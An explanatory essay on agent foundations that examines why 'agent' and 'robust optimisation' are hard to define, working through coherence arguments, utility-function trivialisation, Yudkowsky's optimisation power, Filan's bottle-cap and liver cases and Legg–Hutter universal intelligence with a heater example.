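# Why "agent" and "robustly optimises" are hard to define formally

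## What "agent" and "robustly optimises" are supposed to mean

Agent foundations is a small field within AI safety research that tries to describe agents mathematically. Its researchers use "agent" to mean, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a bacterium. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) roughly asks one of the field's central questions: exactly when does observing that something robustly optimises imply that it works like an agent internally? Loosely, something "robustly optimises" if it keeps bringing about a particular kind of outcome across a wide range of circumstances. Altair provisionally describes an agent's internal workings as a model of the world, a representation of what the system values, and a planning process that uses both to choose actions.

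Nobody can answer the question yet, because it has the form of an if-then statement in which neither the "if" nor the "then" has an accepted definition. Altair concedes that he has no theorem and not even a conjecture, since a conjecture has to be definitely true or false. Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, a page from the wiki that Altair writes for his research group, reports that people tend to feel they know an optimising system when they see one, but that there is no accepted formal definition.

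Many definitions of "agent" have been proposed. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets three requirements: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets five, including "standing intent" and "significance appraisal". The 2025 paper also requires goals that adapt to the environment rather than fixed targets. On a plain reading, this excludes a machine that pursues one unchanging goal with great skill, which is close to the textbook agent of agent foundations. Both definitions also rely on terms, such as "intent" and "goal-directed", that need defining about as much as "agent" does.

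### Why anyone wants the definitions

The case for the field goes back to Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted grounds for confidence that a machine smarter than people would do what its designers intended, even in untested situations, and they did not think testing alone could provide them. In one of their examples, a search program was set up to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution.

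Soares and Fallenstein asked for an exact statement of the problem a system is meant to solve, and an account of why that particular system should be expected to solve it. They drew an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it is hard to say what a practical chess program approximates or why anyone should trust its shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar description for intelligent agents.

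In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares the field with the early theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a definition of computation that captured what engineers wanted to build, they could prove important results without checking them against a machine. Agent foundations has not reached that point, and Altair says its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

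The hoped-for uses of formal definitions are fairly concrete. According to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, everyone who now believes that powerful AI threatens human existence relies on conceptual arguments, and the group wants to turn parts of these into theorems. Dovetail's *Defining agents* describes a criterion that could tell whether and where a given system contains an agent, and would probably also show where the system keeps its values. Altair asks whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like workings, and Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* explains why either answer would be useful. If it does, a system's performance puts a lower limit on how much of an agent it is. If it doesn't, there can be highly capable systems that are not agents, which Dovetail expects to be less dangerous. Some critics doubt that missing definitions are what holds the field back.

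### A heater in two seasons

Most of the proposed definitions draw on the same small stock of mathematical objects. A toy example is enough to introduce them.

Suppose a device controls a heater. Each minute it reads a thermometer, which shows cold, comfortable or hot, and then sets the heater to on or off for that minute. The device's environment is everything it acts on and receives readings from, which here means the heater, the room and the weather. There are two possible environments, winter and summer. In winter the room is comfortable while the heater is on and cold while it is off. In summer the room is hot while the heater is on and comfortable while it is off. The room starts out comfortable in both, so the first reading doesn't show which environment the device is in.

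The history is the record of readings and actions so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. One policy is "always on", which ignores the history. Another is "wait and see", which keeps the heater off until the first cold reading and on from then on.

To compare the two, we need a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Here, utility is the number of comfortable minutes out of ten.

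| Policy | Utility in winter | Utility in summer |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10 | 0 |
| Wait and see | 9 | 10 |

"Wait and see" loses one minute in winter because it can detect the season only by letting the room go cold once.

Which policy is better depends on how likely each season is, so we also need a probability measure, which assigns the possible environments weights that add up to one. If winter has probability p, "always on" has an expected utility of 10p, and "wait and see" has 9p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − p. At even odds the scores are 5 and 9.5, so "wait and see" is better. It stays better until p reaches 10/11, or about 91%. Above that, "always on" is better, even though the devices are the same and only the weights have changed.

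Soares and Fallenstein point out that writing down a utility function and computing its expected value does not fully specify the problem. One must also decide which possible worlds to include, what weights to give them and how to score a system in each. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave an influential answer for the simpler task of prediction, which was to include every environment that a computer program could generate and give the simpler ones more weight.

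Simplicity here usually means a short description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies an object in some chosen programming language. Altair would use something like it to weight environments, and would also apply it to policies. "Wait and see" takes one line to write. A look-up table could encode the same behaviour by pairing every possible sequence of readings with an action, but for ten minutes and three possible readings it would need 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 rows. For an hour it would need more than 10²⁸. A limit on description length should therefore exclude such tables while still allowing short rules like "wait and see".

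However, a short program can also print the whole table by running the rule on every possible sequence, so the shortest program for the table is short too. A measure that separates the table from the rule has to be based on the policy as actually built. Altair presumes that a good definition of policies would come with such a measure, but he does not supply one.

(The example also keeps the device neatly apart from the room, with only readings and actions passing between them. Real agents are embedded in the world they act on, which makes everything harder.)

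### Behaviour and structure

The table and the one-line rule switch the heater on and off at exactly the same moments, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the room. They have the same behaviour (what a system brings about) but different structures (how it does so). Altair asks whether one can infer a system's structure from its behaviour.

Much of the confusion over the word "agent" comes from conflating these. Altair reserves the word for a structure and uses "policy" for anything that may or may not have that structure. In a later comment on his post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, similarly describes agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. By contrast, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, without mentioning a planner or a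 world model. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that accounts based on an outside observer's interpretation leave out how an action gets started. So two researchers can agree about everything a look-up table does and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

A policy can also behave well without having any interesting internal structure. Altair gives the example of a policy for escaping loop-free mazes, where "Stay against the left wall" always works. He therefore wants to see good performance across a *diverse* class of environments before drawing any conclusion about structure.

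Looking inside a system doesn't yet settle whether it is an agent, either. John Wentworth, whose version of the problem made it popular in the field, described his experience with the bacterium *E. coli* on the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Biologists have detailed models of its chemistry as huge systems of interacting quantities. The bacterium intuitively seems to be doing something agent-like, but Wentworth knew of no good way to get from the low-level model to that description.

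"Optimise" also has two meanings. In computing, an optimisation algorithm is a program that searches among candidates for one with a high score, such as the shortest route between two towns. Optimisation can also be a physical process, like a team of people building a house. Alex Flint opens *The ground of optimization* by asking how the two are related. The program can return a route and leave the world much as it was, whereas the builders change the world by adding a house. Agent foundations research is mostly about the physical kind, which Dovetail's *Optimization* describes as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, the set of all conditions a system could be in.

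Physical optimisation in this sense need not involve any search. A ball that rolls into a valley ends up in a small region, but nothing in the ball compares valleys. Dovetail therefore uses the term optimising *system* whenever the state of the whole moves up some ordering, and *optimiser* only where one can credit a particular part with the movement. One search can also produce another. As Evan Hubinger explains in his AXRP interview (2021), training a neural network is an optimisation algorithm that searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may or may not run an optimisation of its own.

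"Robustly" covers at least two ideas. The heater controller might be robust because it does well in both summer and winter, or because the room returns to a comfortable temperature after someone has left the door open. A definition that captures one idea may not capture the other.

### What makes a definition a good one

Dovetail admits that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, and that part of the job is to find definitions that people will generally accept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of "explication" can help here. It means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. His stock example is *fish*. The everyday concept, which once included whales, is good enough for fishmongers, but biologists did better with *piscis*, which *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) glosses as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate".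 This definition excludes whales.

Carnap judged a replacement for a vague concept by four standards, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in the contexts that matter. It should be more exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many laws or prove many theorems. Among candidates that do equally well on these three standards, the simplest is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, notes that there is no single correct replacement, because the old concept is vague. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject. Carnap answered that many traditional problems exist because ordinary language is vague, and that nothing is lost when they disappear.

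A definition of "agent" therefore doesn't have to match intuition in every case. One that counts a thermostat as a very feeble agent may still be good if it is fruitful elsewhere. Altair suggests Shannon's measure of information as a model. Shannon derived the measure from a few intuitive axioms, and people found the derivation a strong reason to adopt it. If some natural criterion of robust optimisation turned out to force one particular internal structure, that would be a similar reason to call that structure an agent. The difficulty is that people have to choose a definition before they can see which theorems it leads to.

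The literature on agents adds two further requirements. The first is that the definition must not apply to everything, since one can always claim that a system was aiming at exactly what it did. Dovetail does not regard this claim as a serious threat, but expects a good definition to show what is wrong with it.

The second demand is that the verdict should not depend on arbitrary choices, as the ranking of the two heater policies depended on the odds of winter. Abel and colleagues think no definition can fully meet this demand, because any judgement about agency needs prior choices, such as where the system ends and which goals count as meaningful. They call these choices a reference frame. They offer a philosophical argument for this view, not a proof. I suspect most of Carnap's readers would agree that he could have accepted a choice that serves a stated purpose. The problem arises when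 the verdict depends on a choice that the purpose doesn't settle.

Researchers try out their definitions on a handful of awkward cases:

- A stone falls to the ground from wherever one lets go of it, and hardly anyone wants to call it an agent.
- A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature and responds to what it senses, using a mechanism of very few parts.
- A bottle cap, an example that Filan credits in large part to his fellow researcher Abram Demski, confines water that could otherwise end up almost anywhere, and does so by staying put.
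- A tree grows towards the light and puts out new shoots after damage, but has no brain in which to look for a plan.
- A look-up table can match the best possible policy action for action, and there is nothing in it except a list.

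## Why every behaviour can be said to pursue some goal

The best-known candidate definition comes from economics and game theory, where an agent is anything that maximises expected utility. But all the awkward cases are agents under this definition, and the proof takes only a few lines.

If an agent is defined as a system whose policy achieves the highest possible expected utility for at least one utility function, then every system with a policy is an agent. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets utility 1 in every environment, and no policy can get more, so it is optimal.

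Consider a device that turns the heater on in odd minutes and off in even ones, and ignores the thermometer. If utility is the number of comfortable minutes, it scores 5 out of 10 in both seasons. But suppose utility is instead the number of minutes in which the heater's setting matches the device's own pattern:

| Policy | Comfortable minutes (winter, summer) | Minutes matching the pattern (winter, summer) |
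|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |
| Always on | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Wait and see | 9, 10 | 4, 5 |

The alternating device is now perfect, and it stays perfect whatever the odds of winter.

Rohin Shah uses this minute-by-minute version in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). His utility function U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. He notes that others had given the construction before him. If the policy acts at random, the function must instead assign 1 to every action the policy might take. The policy is then optimal, though tied with other policies.

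It is even easier to assign goals to stones and bottle caps. We can treat a bottle cap as having only one available action, staying put, which it performs perfectly. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal "set the temperature to 20°".

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the definition too. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, sets out the argument this way. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviours are goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system's behaviour goal-directed. The reply argues that Shah has missed something important but accepts that this argument is technically sound.

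### A reward of zero

An even simpler utility function gives zero reward whatever happens. Every policy then earns zero, so they all tie for best. Abel and colleagues trace this result to Stuart Russell (1998) and to Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), who were working on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. If someone records a skilled driver and asks for a reward function under which the driving is optimal, zero everywhere is a correct answer, but it is useless for working out what the driver is trying to achieve.

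Requiring the policy to be strictly better than its rivals rules out the zero reward, but it doesn't fix the definition. The policy still meets this requirement under the tailor-made function, which scores it above any other policy that ever acts differently.

The zero reward does show how little behaviour reveals about goals. The problem gets worse if we don't know what the system believes. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Lionel Levine (2026) notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. For example, keeping the heater always on is ideal for a device that wants the room comfortable and is certain that it is winter, but also for one that wants the room hot and is certain that it is summer.

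Inverse reinforcement learning researchers avoid this problem by adding a principle that favours some reward functions over others. Abel and colleagues mention Occam's razor, which favours simple ones, and maximum entropy, which favours the least committal explanation that still matches the behaviour. In their terms, the choice of principle is arbitrary and belongs to the reference frame.

Calling the choice of principle "arbitrary" seems too strong in the driver's case, because an engineer who wants to predict how the driver will handle a new road can try several principles and keep the one that predicts best. But someone who asks whether a stone has any goals has no such test, unless prediction is part of the definition.

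### Restricting what utility can depend on

The tailor-made function looks like cheating because it depends only on the device's switch settings, not on the room. An obvious fix is to make utility depend only on results.

The standard illustration is a sequence of trades that philosophers call a money pump. Someone will pay one coin to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A. If she starts with A and ten coins, after one round she has A and seven coins. If only her final holdings count, and more coins are better, she has made a mistake, because she could have kept A and all ten coins by refusing every swap.

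If utility can depend on whole histories, she may have made no mistake. Her behaviour is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which she makes all three swaps and 0 to every other history. A less contrived possibility is that she enjoys haggling and finds an afternoon of it worth three coins. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but we wouldn't call her irrational, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

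Calling the trader irrational assumes that only her final holdings count and that she prefers more coins to fewer. Without the second assumption, she might want to get rid of her coins, and paying for pointless swaps would be a sensible way to do that.

A "result" is also hard to define. If it means the complete physical state of the world at the end of the day, the restriction rules out very little. That state includes the receipts for the three swaps and the trader's memory of making them, so a utility function can still assign a higher value to her having swapped. Preventing this requires a coarser description of the state, such as only the item and the number of coins she holds, and someone has to choose what the description includes. But if only final holdings count, the utility function can't represent a desire for a holiday, or a desire to keep a promise for its own sake.

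A compromise is to score each moment and add up the scores. This allows the trip to Paris. For the heater, suppose each minute's score depends only on whether the room is cold, comfortable or hot. In winter, the alternating device switches the room between comfortable and cold. If either had a higher score, the device could do better by keeping to the setting that produces it, once the first minute had revealed the season. So its policy can be optimal only if comfortable and cold have the same score. In summer it switches the room between hot and comfortable, so those must have the same score too. All three conditions must therefore score the same, and such a utility function differs from the zero reward only by a constant. If we exclude it, the alternating device is no longer an agent.

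But a heater whose switch has jammed in the "on" position still counts as pursuing a goal. Its policy is optimal if hot scores higher than comfortable and comfortable scores higher than cold, and it behaves exactly like a device built to make the room as warm as possible. The restriction therefore excludes one trivial device but admits another that is much like the broken thermostat.

We can justify a restriction of this kind for a person by asking her whether she enjoyed the haggling. We need some other justification for a stone or a neural network, because what the system wants is what we are trying to determine.

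We might try to identify a system's goal from how the system came about. Levine observes that reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, makes an objective explicit by scoring their actions with a numerical reward. But he adds that a trained agent often doesn't adopt this reward as its own utility function, especially in situations that differ from its training. So even if we know the reward, we may not know what the agent is pursuing.

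The purpose of the definition is a more promising basis for restricting which utility functions count. People who worry about powerful AI mostly worry about systems that push the world towards particular outcomes, so they can reasonably exclude utility functions that are only about the system's own movements. Carnap's approach allows a choice made on such grounds. The drawback is that the definition then separates agents from everything else mostly through this restriction, and only slightly through the phrase "maximises expected utility".

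### Coherence

Many people in AI safety have hoped to show from rationality alone that sufficiently capable systems will pursue goals in the ordinary, worrying sense. They argue that such a system won't throw away things it values, that a system that never does so must maximise expected utility, and that a system that maximises expected utility will pursue goals in this sense. Arguments of this kind are known as coherence arguments.

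The piece of mathematics that people most often cite for them is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as a 90% chance of a comfortable night and a 10% chance of a cold one. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries. Either she likes the first at least as much as the second, or she likes the second at least as much as the first, or both.
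- Transitivity: her comparisons carry over along a chain. If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she also likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if X is strictly preferred to Y, then for any Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, a p chance of X and otherwise Z is strictly preferred to a p chance of Y and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if X is strictly preferred to Y, and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly preferred to Y, and Y is strictly preferred to some other mixture of X and Z. Both mixtures must give X and Z some chance.

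If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function on outcomes such that they prefer one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. If their preferences violate any of the four, no such function exists. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

These axioms do rule out some patterns of choice. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people choose between pairs of gambles in a way that violates independence, and they often stand by their choices after someone explains the conflict. But the theorem allows an outcome to be anything, from a final holding of coins to an entire history of the universe. If outcomes are histories, the trader who goes round in a circle need not violate transitivity, because holding A at the start and holding A after three swaps belong to different histories.

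Shah adds that most of the axioms are about probabilities. In a world where the result of each action is certain, they require only a transitive ranking of outcomes. An observer who sees the system bring about one history can always rank that history first. So knowing only that a system is coherent doesn't tell us what it will do.

He disputes the claim that intelligence alone makes a system goal-directed. He accepts that people might build goal-directed systems for other reasons, but treats that as a separate question. If he is right, people may be able to build a highly capable system that can be modelled as an expected utility maximiser but doesn't pursue goals in the way that makes such maximisers dangerous.

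Grace agrees that any behaviour is consistent with coherence but thinks this misses how coherence affects behaviour in practice. Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, but forecasting requires only probabilities, and coherence could make some behaviours much more likely without making any impossible.

Her other objection is that a system can look coherent from the outside without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. An observer could rationalise this by supposing that the program prefers to accept offers. But if the program internally has preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently from one choice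 to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

This pressure can work through the system itself, through its makers, or through competition with less wasteful systems. Grace expects the result to look like a less conflicted version of the original. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. Because it also stops working against itself, it will tend to push the world harder in the direction it already favoured.

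That seems a plausible account of which systems we should expect to see, though Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is and points out that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It is less helpful as a *definition* of agency, because it starts from a system that already has preferences. Grace admits that it isn't clear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference, and compares this to the unclear definition of "agent".

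In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step, the common claim that a theorem shows anything that fails to maximise expected utility can end up with less than it could have had. He finds that none of the theorems people cite for this claim establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only a person's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about policies that some other policy beats, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

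In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson set out money-pump arguments for each of the four axioms. These rest on assumptions about how the victim will choose, so their conclusions are not theorems. Completeness is the axiom to examine, because he also assumes it in his arguments for the other three.

Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though one always has to choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

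In the money pump for completeness, she starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she ends up a dollar worse off. Thornley points out that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can adopt the rule of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she then won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. He argues that this rule protects her from every money pump for completeness. It also never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

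So she avoids waste, and no utility function represents her preferences among eggs, albums and dollars. This is consistent with Shah's claim that a utility function can be found for any behaviour, because her actions, like everyone's, still maximise some tailor-made function of whole histories. Even a bottle cap's behaviour maximises expected utility in this sense, so the test is too easy to pass. Requiring a utility function to represent someone's preferences may be too strict, because a sensible person with a wedding album would fail.

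### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, has the same problem. It represents a goal as a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to those the agent would like to receive. The agent then favours policies whose observations will be unsurprising under g. In Levine's example, a creature whose g is concentrated near a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so minimising the total expected surprise is the same as maximising the expected sum of log g(x), which is a utility function. Conversely, any bounded utility on observations can be turned into a g by raising e to the utility of each observation and dividing by the total. The utility then equals log g plus a constant. If "comfortable" has utility 1 and the other two readings have utility 0,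 then g gives "comfortable" about 58% and "cold" and "hot" about 21% each. A g that gives all three the same probability corresponds to a reward of zero. If the device also observes a log of its own switch settings, there is a g that suits the alternating heater. Active inference also rewards policies for the information they are expected to bring in, which can change which policy is best for a given g. But this second term doesn't limit which distributions count as goals, and it hardly matters if the utility is multiplied by a large enough number before being converted.

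### What a definition has to exclude

Anyone who proposes a definition of "agent" should therefore be able to name some systems it excludes and explain why. The explanation can't simply be that those systems obviously have no goals, because the definition was supposed to explain what having a goal means. Definitions of optimisation that don't use utility functions must meet the same requirement because, as Dovetail points out, any outcome can be called the target.

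Most people would want a definition of "agent" to exclude the jammed heater but include a device carefully designed to overheat the room. The two do the same thing in winter and in summer, so a definition that separates them has to appeal to something other than their actual behaviour, such as what is inside them or what they would do if the world worked differently.

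## Scoring optimisation by results: unlikely outcomes and success in many environments

Bricks and timber almost never fall into the shape of a house by themselves, so a finished house is strong evidence that builders made it. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this idea to define a numerical score for optimisation, which compares what happened with what would have happened by default.

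### Optimisation power

The calculation uses a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a reference measure, which gives the probability of each outcome without optimisation. If p is the total probability of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, the optimisation power is −log₂ p bits. Each extra bit means that an outcome at least this good was half as likely without optimisation.

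Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system brings about the fourth best. Then p is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the score is 8 bits. If the four best outcomes had a combined probability of one quarter by default, the same result would score only 2 bits.

Yudkowsky takes logarithms because the probabilities are usually tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. (Terminology varies here. Dovetail uses "optimization power" for the amount of optimisation per unit of time.)

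The scores in the heater example depend heavily on the reference measure. We can rank outcomes by the number of comfortable minutes out of ten. For the default, we could let a coin toss set the switch each minute, which gives 1,024 equally likely sequences. In winter, only one sequence keeps the room comfortable throughout, so "always on" scores 10 bits. "Wait and see" gives nine comfortable minutes, as do ten of the sequences, so it scores log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. These scores would change if we took the default to be a room with no heater.

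| Policy | Coin-toss default (winter, summer) | No-heater default (winter, summer) |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10, 0 | infinite, 0 |
| Wait and see | 6.5, 10 | infinite, 0 |

Without a heater the room is always cold in winter, so any comfort has probability zero and the score for achieving it is infinite. In summer the room is comfortable anyway, so "wait and see" gets no credit for leaving it alone. Yudkowsky's post offers some support for each default. He suggests counting outcomes when there are finitely many, but also describes the measure as the probabilities that would hold without optimisation.

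The preference ordering also has to come from outside the scoring method. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, we can always claim that a mind wanted exactly the string that came up, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is that stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. Specifying the string as the mind's goal takes about 30 bits and saves about 30 in describing the tosses, so the total gets no shorter.

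Yudkowsky adds that something counts as an optimiser only if no better description makes talk of optimisation unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. He stresses that this rule depends more on the observer's knowledge than on physics. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a set of moving parts, without needing to treat the person as an optimiser. Two observers can therefore reach different verdicts about the same person.

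One commenter on the post also pointed out that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* one, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by default. Another noted that the score doesn't account for the number of attempts. A third compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks. The second task seems to need a more powerful optimiser, but if the two landscapes are the same size and each has one highest point, reaching it gets the same score.

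Yudkowsky replied to the third that he was measuring the size of the target, not how hard it is to find by a particular kind of search. A problem that one mind can't solve may be trivial for another. That seems a fair defence of the score as a measure of *results*. It also means that we can't learn from the score how a system got its results, which matters in the next two examples.

### The bottle cap and the liver

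Filan's 2018 post considers a programmer who wants to know, before running a newly trained neural network, whether it does any optimisation of its own. Filan argues that a family of definitions, including Yudkowsky's, gives the wrong answer. These definitions count a system as optimising a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist, or did some other random thing.

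The bottle cap fits this description. Suppose a bottle contains 100 molecules of water, and without a cap each would be inside only half the time, independently of the others. The default probability that all 100 are inside is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The cap keeps them all inside, so it scores 100 bits, ten times what the heater scores for a perfect ten minutes under the coin-toss default. Half a litre of real water has more than 10²⁵ molecules, so on the same assumptions the cap would score more than 10²⁵ bits.

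Filan uses the cap to challenge the premise that a large gap between the result and the default is enough for optimisation. Yudkowsky's rule about better descriptions excludes the cap, because it is simpler to call it a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan accepts that the cap therefore fails Yudkowsky's full definition, and he doesn't find his own example very compelling. But he is uneasy about relying on the rule. A program might fall short of the optimum in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and he thinks it should surely still count as an optimiser. Someone with the source code can also compute the program's behaviour mechanically, so a definition that relies on our inability to do this fails in exactly the case the programmer cares about.

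The defence amends the premise to say that a large gap is enough as long as the system has no simple mechanical description. Filan's second example, his liver, is a counterexample to this amended premise. A liver is complicated and hard to describe. Without it, Filan would be dead and unable to earn money, so his bank balance is far higher than it would otherwise be. Given how the rest of his body works, it's hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

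Filan prefers to say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, although he considers this a less precise description of what it does. One commenter couldn't see why it was less precise, and I think they have a point. To predict a liver's behaviour from the claim that it maximises a bank balance, we would first have to work out what the body needs in order to go to work. If the ordinary description predicts the liver better, Yudkowsky's rule excludes this example too.

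Other commenters tried to change the definition:

- Both the cap and the liver come from earlier optimisation, by engineers and by evolution, so perhaps they are only "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan answered that this would also put the earth's crust downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then added that the system must be causally downstream.
- The liver affects the bank balance only by way of its owner's health, so we might call it a health optimiser. The proposer saw that this needs a penalty for complicated goals, since otherwise the best description of anything is that it maximises its own exact physical effects. The penalty might also depend on the observer, as a medical scientist finds "breaks down toxins" simpler than most people do.
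- An optimiser might need senses, at least two options and a link between them that tends to raise the objective. The cap has no senses and one option. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account.
- A superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on the bottle even if people tried hard to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in a much narrower range of circumstances.

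The last suggestion is to measure success across many circumstances instead of a single result. *The ground of optimization* also claims to resolve Filan's cases by looking at recovery from disturbance.

A more sceptical commenter held that "optimiser" is only a label for things we don't understand. He argued that bubbles in boiling water grow, move towards lower pressure, split and disappear much as bacteria do, but we don't credit bubbles with goals because we know how they work. Someone replied that a program for a standard optimisation algorithm still seems to be optimising even when we understand it down to the physics.

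Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives a counterexample in the other direction. In it, Filan is playing the board game Go, thinking hard and choosing good moves. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, so the definition implies that he isn't optimising for a win. This suggests that beating the default isn't necessary for optimisation, just as the bottle cap suggests that it isn't sufficient.

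One reply was that if Filan wants his side to win by any means, failing to hand over to Shin really is a shortcoming, but if he wants to win by himself, he is doing well. This reply saves the definition by choosing the goal carefully, which works only if something stops us from choosing a goal to fit any behaviour.

### Universal intelligence

Yudkowsky called intelligence efficient optimisation across domains, rather than equating it with a number of bits in one domain. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a similarly broad measure in 2007. They had found that definitions of intelligence from across the cognitive sciences converge on one idea, which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

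Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, makes this exact. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program could generate. K(μ) is the description length of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in it, which Legg and Hutter limit to between 0 and 1. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

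AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, gets the best possible score because it maximises expected reward using these same weights. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate a policy's exact score, because no program can find the description length of every object.

The measure makes agency a matter of degree. A bottle cap gets a little reward from environments that reward staying put. A heater jammed in the "on" position gets reward in winter but not in summer. A look-up table gets the same score as the rule it copies, because the score depends only on the policy. The measure also assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment, with observations and rewards passing to the agent and actions passing to the environment.

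The measure cannot rank policies if all environments count equally. Hibbard (2008) showed this with a "no free lunch" result for a version of the measure built from machines with finitely many states. In results of this kind, for every environment that rewards an action there is another that punishes it just as much, so every policy gets the same total. Someone therefore has to decide which environments get more weight.

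Legg and Hutter leave this to description length, but that depends on the programming language or, formally, on the "reference machine", a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). This dependence is usually harmless, because a program written for one machine will run on another with a translator in front of it, so changing machines changes every description length by at most the length of a translator. But universal intelligence puts description length in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

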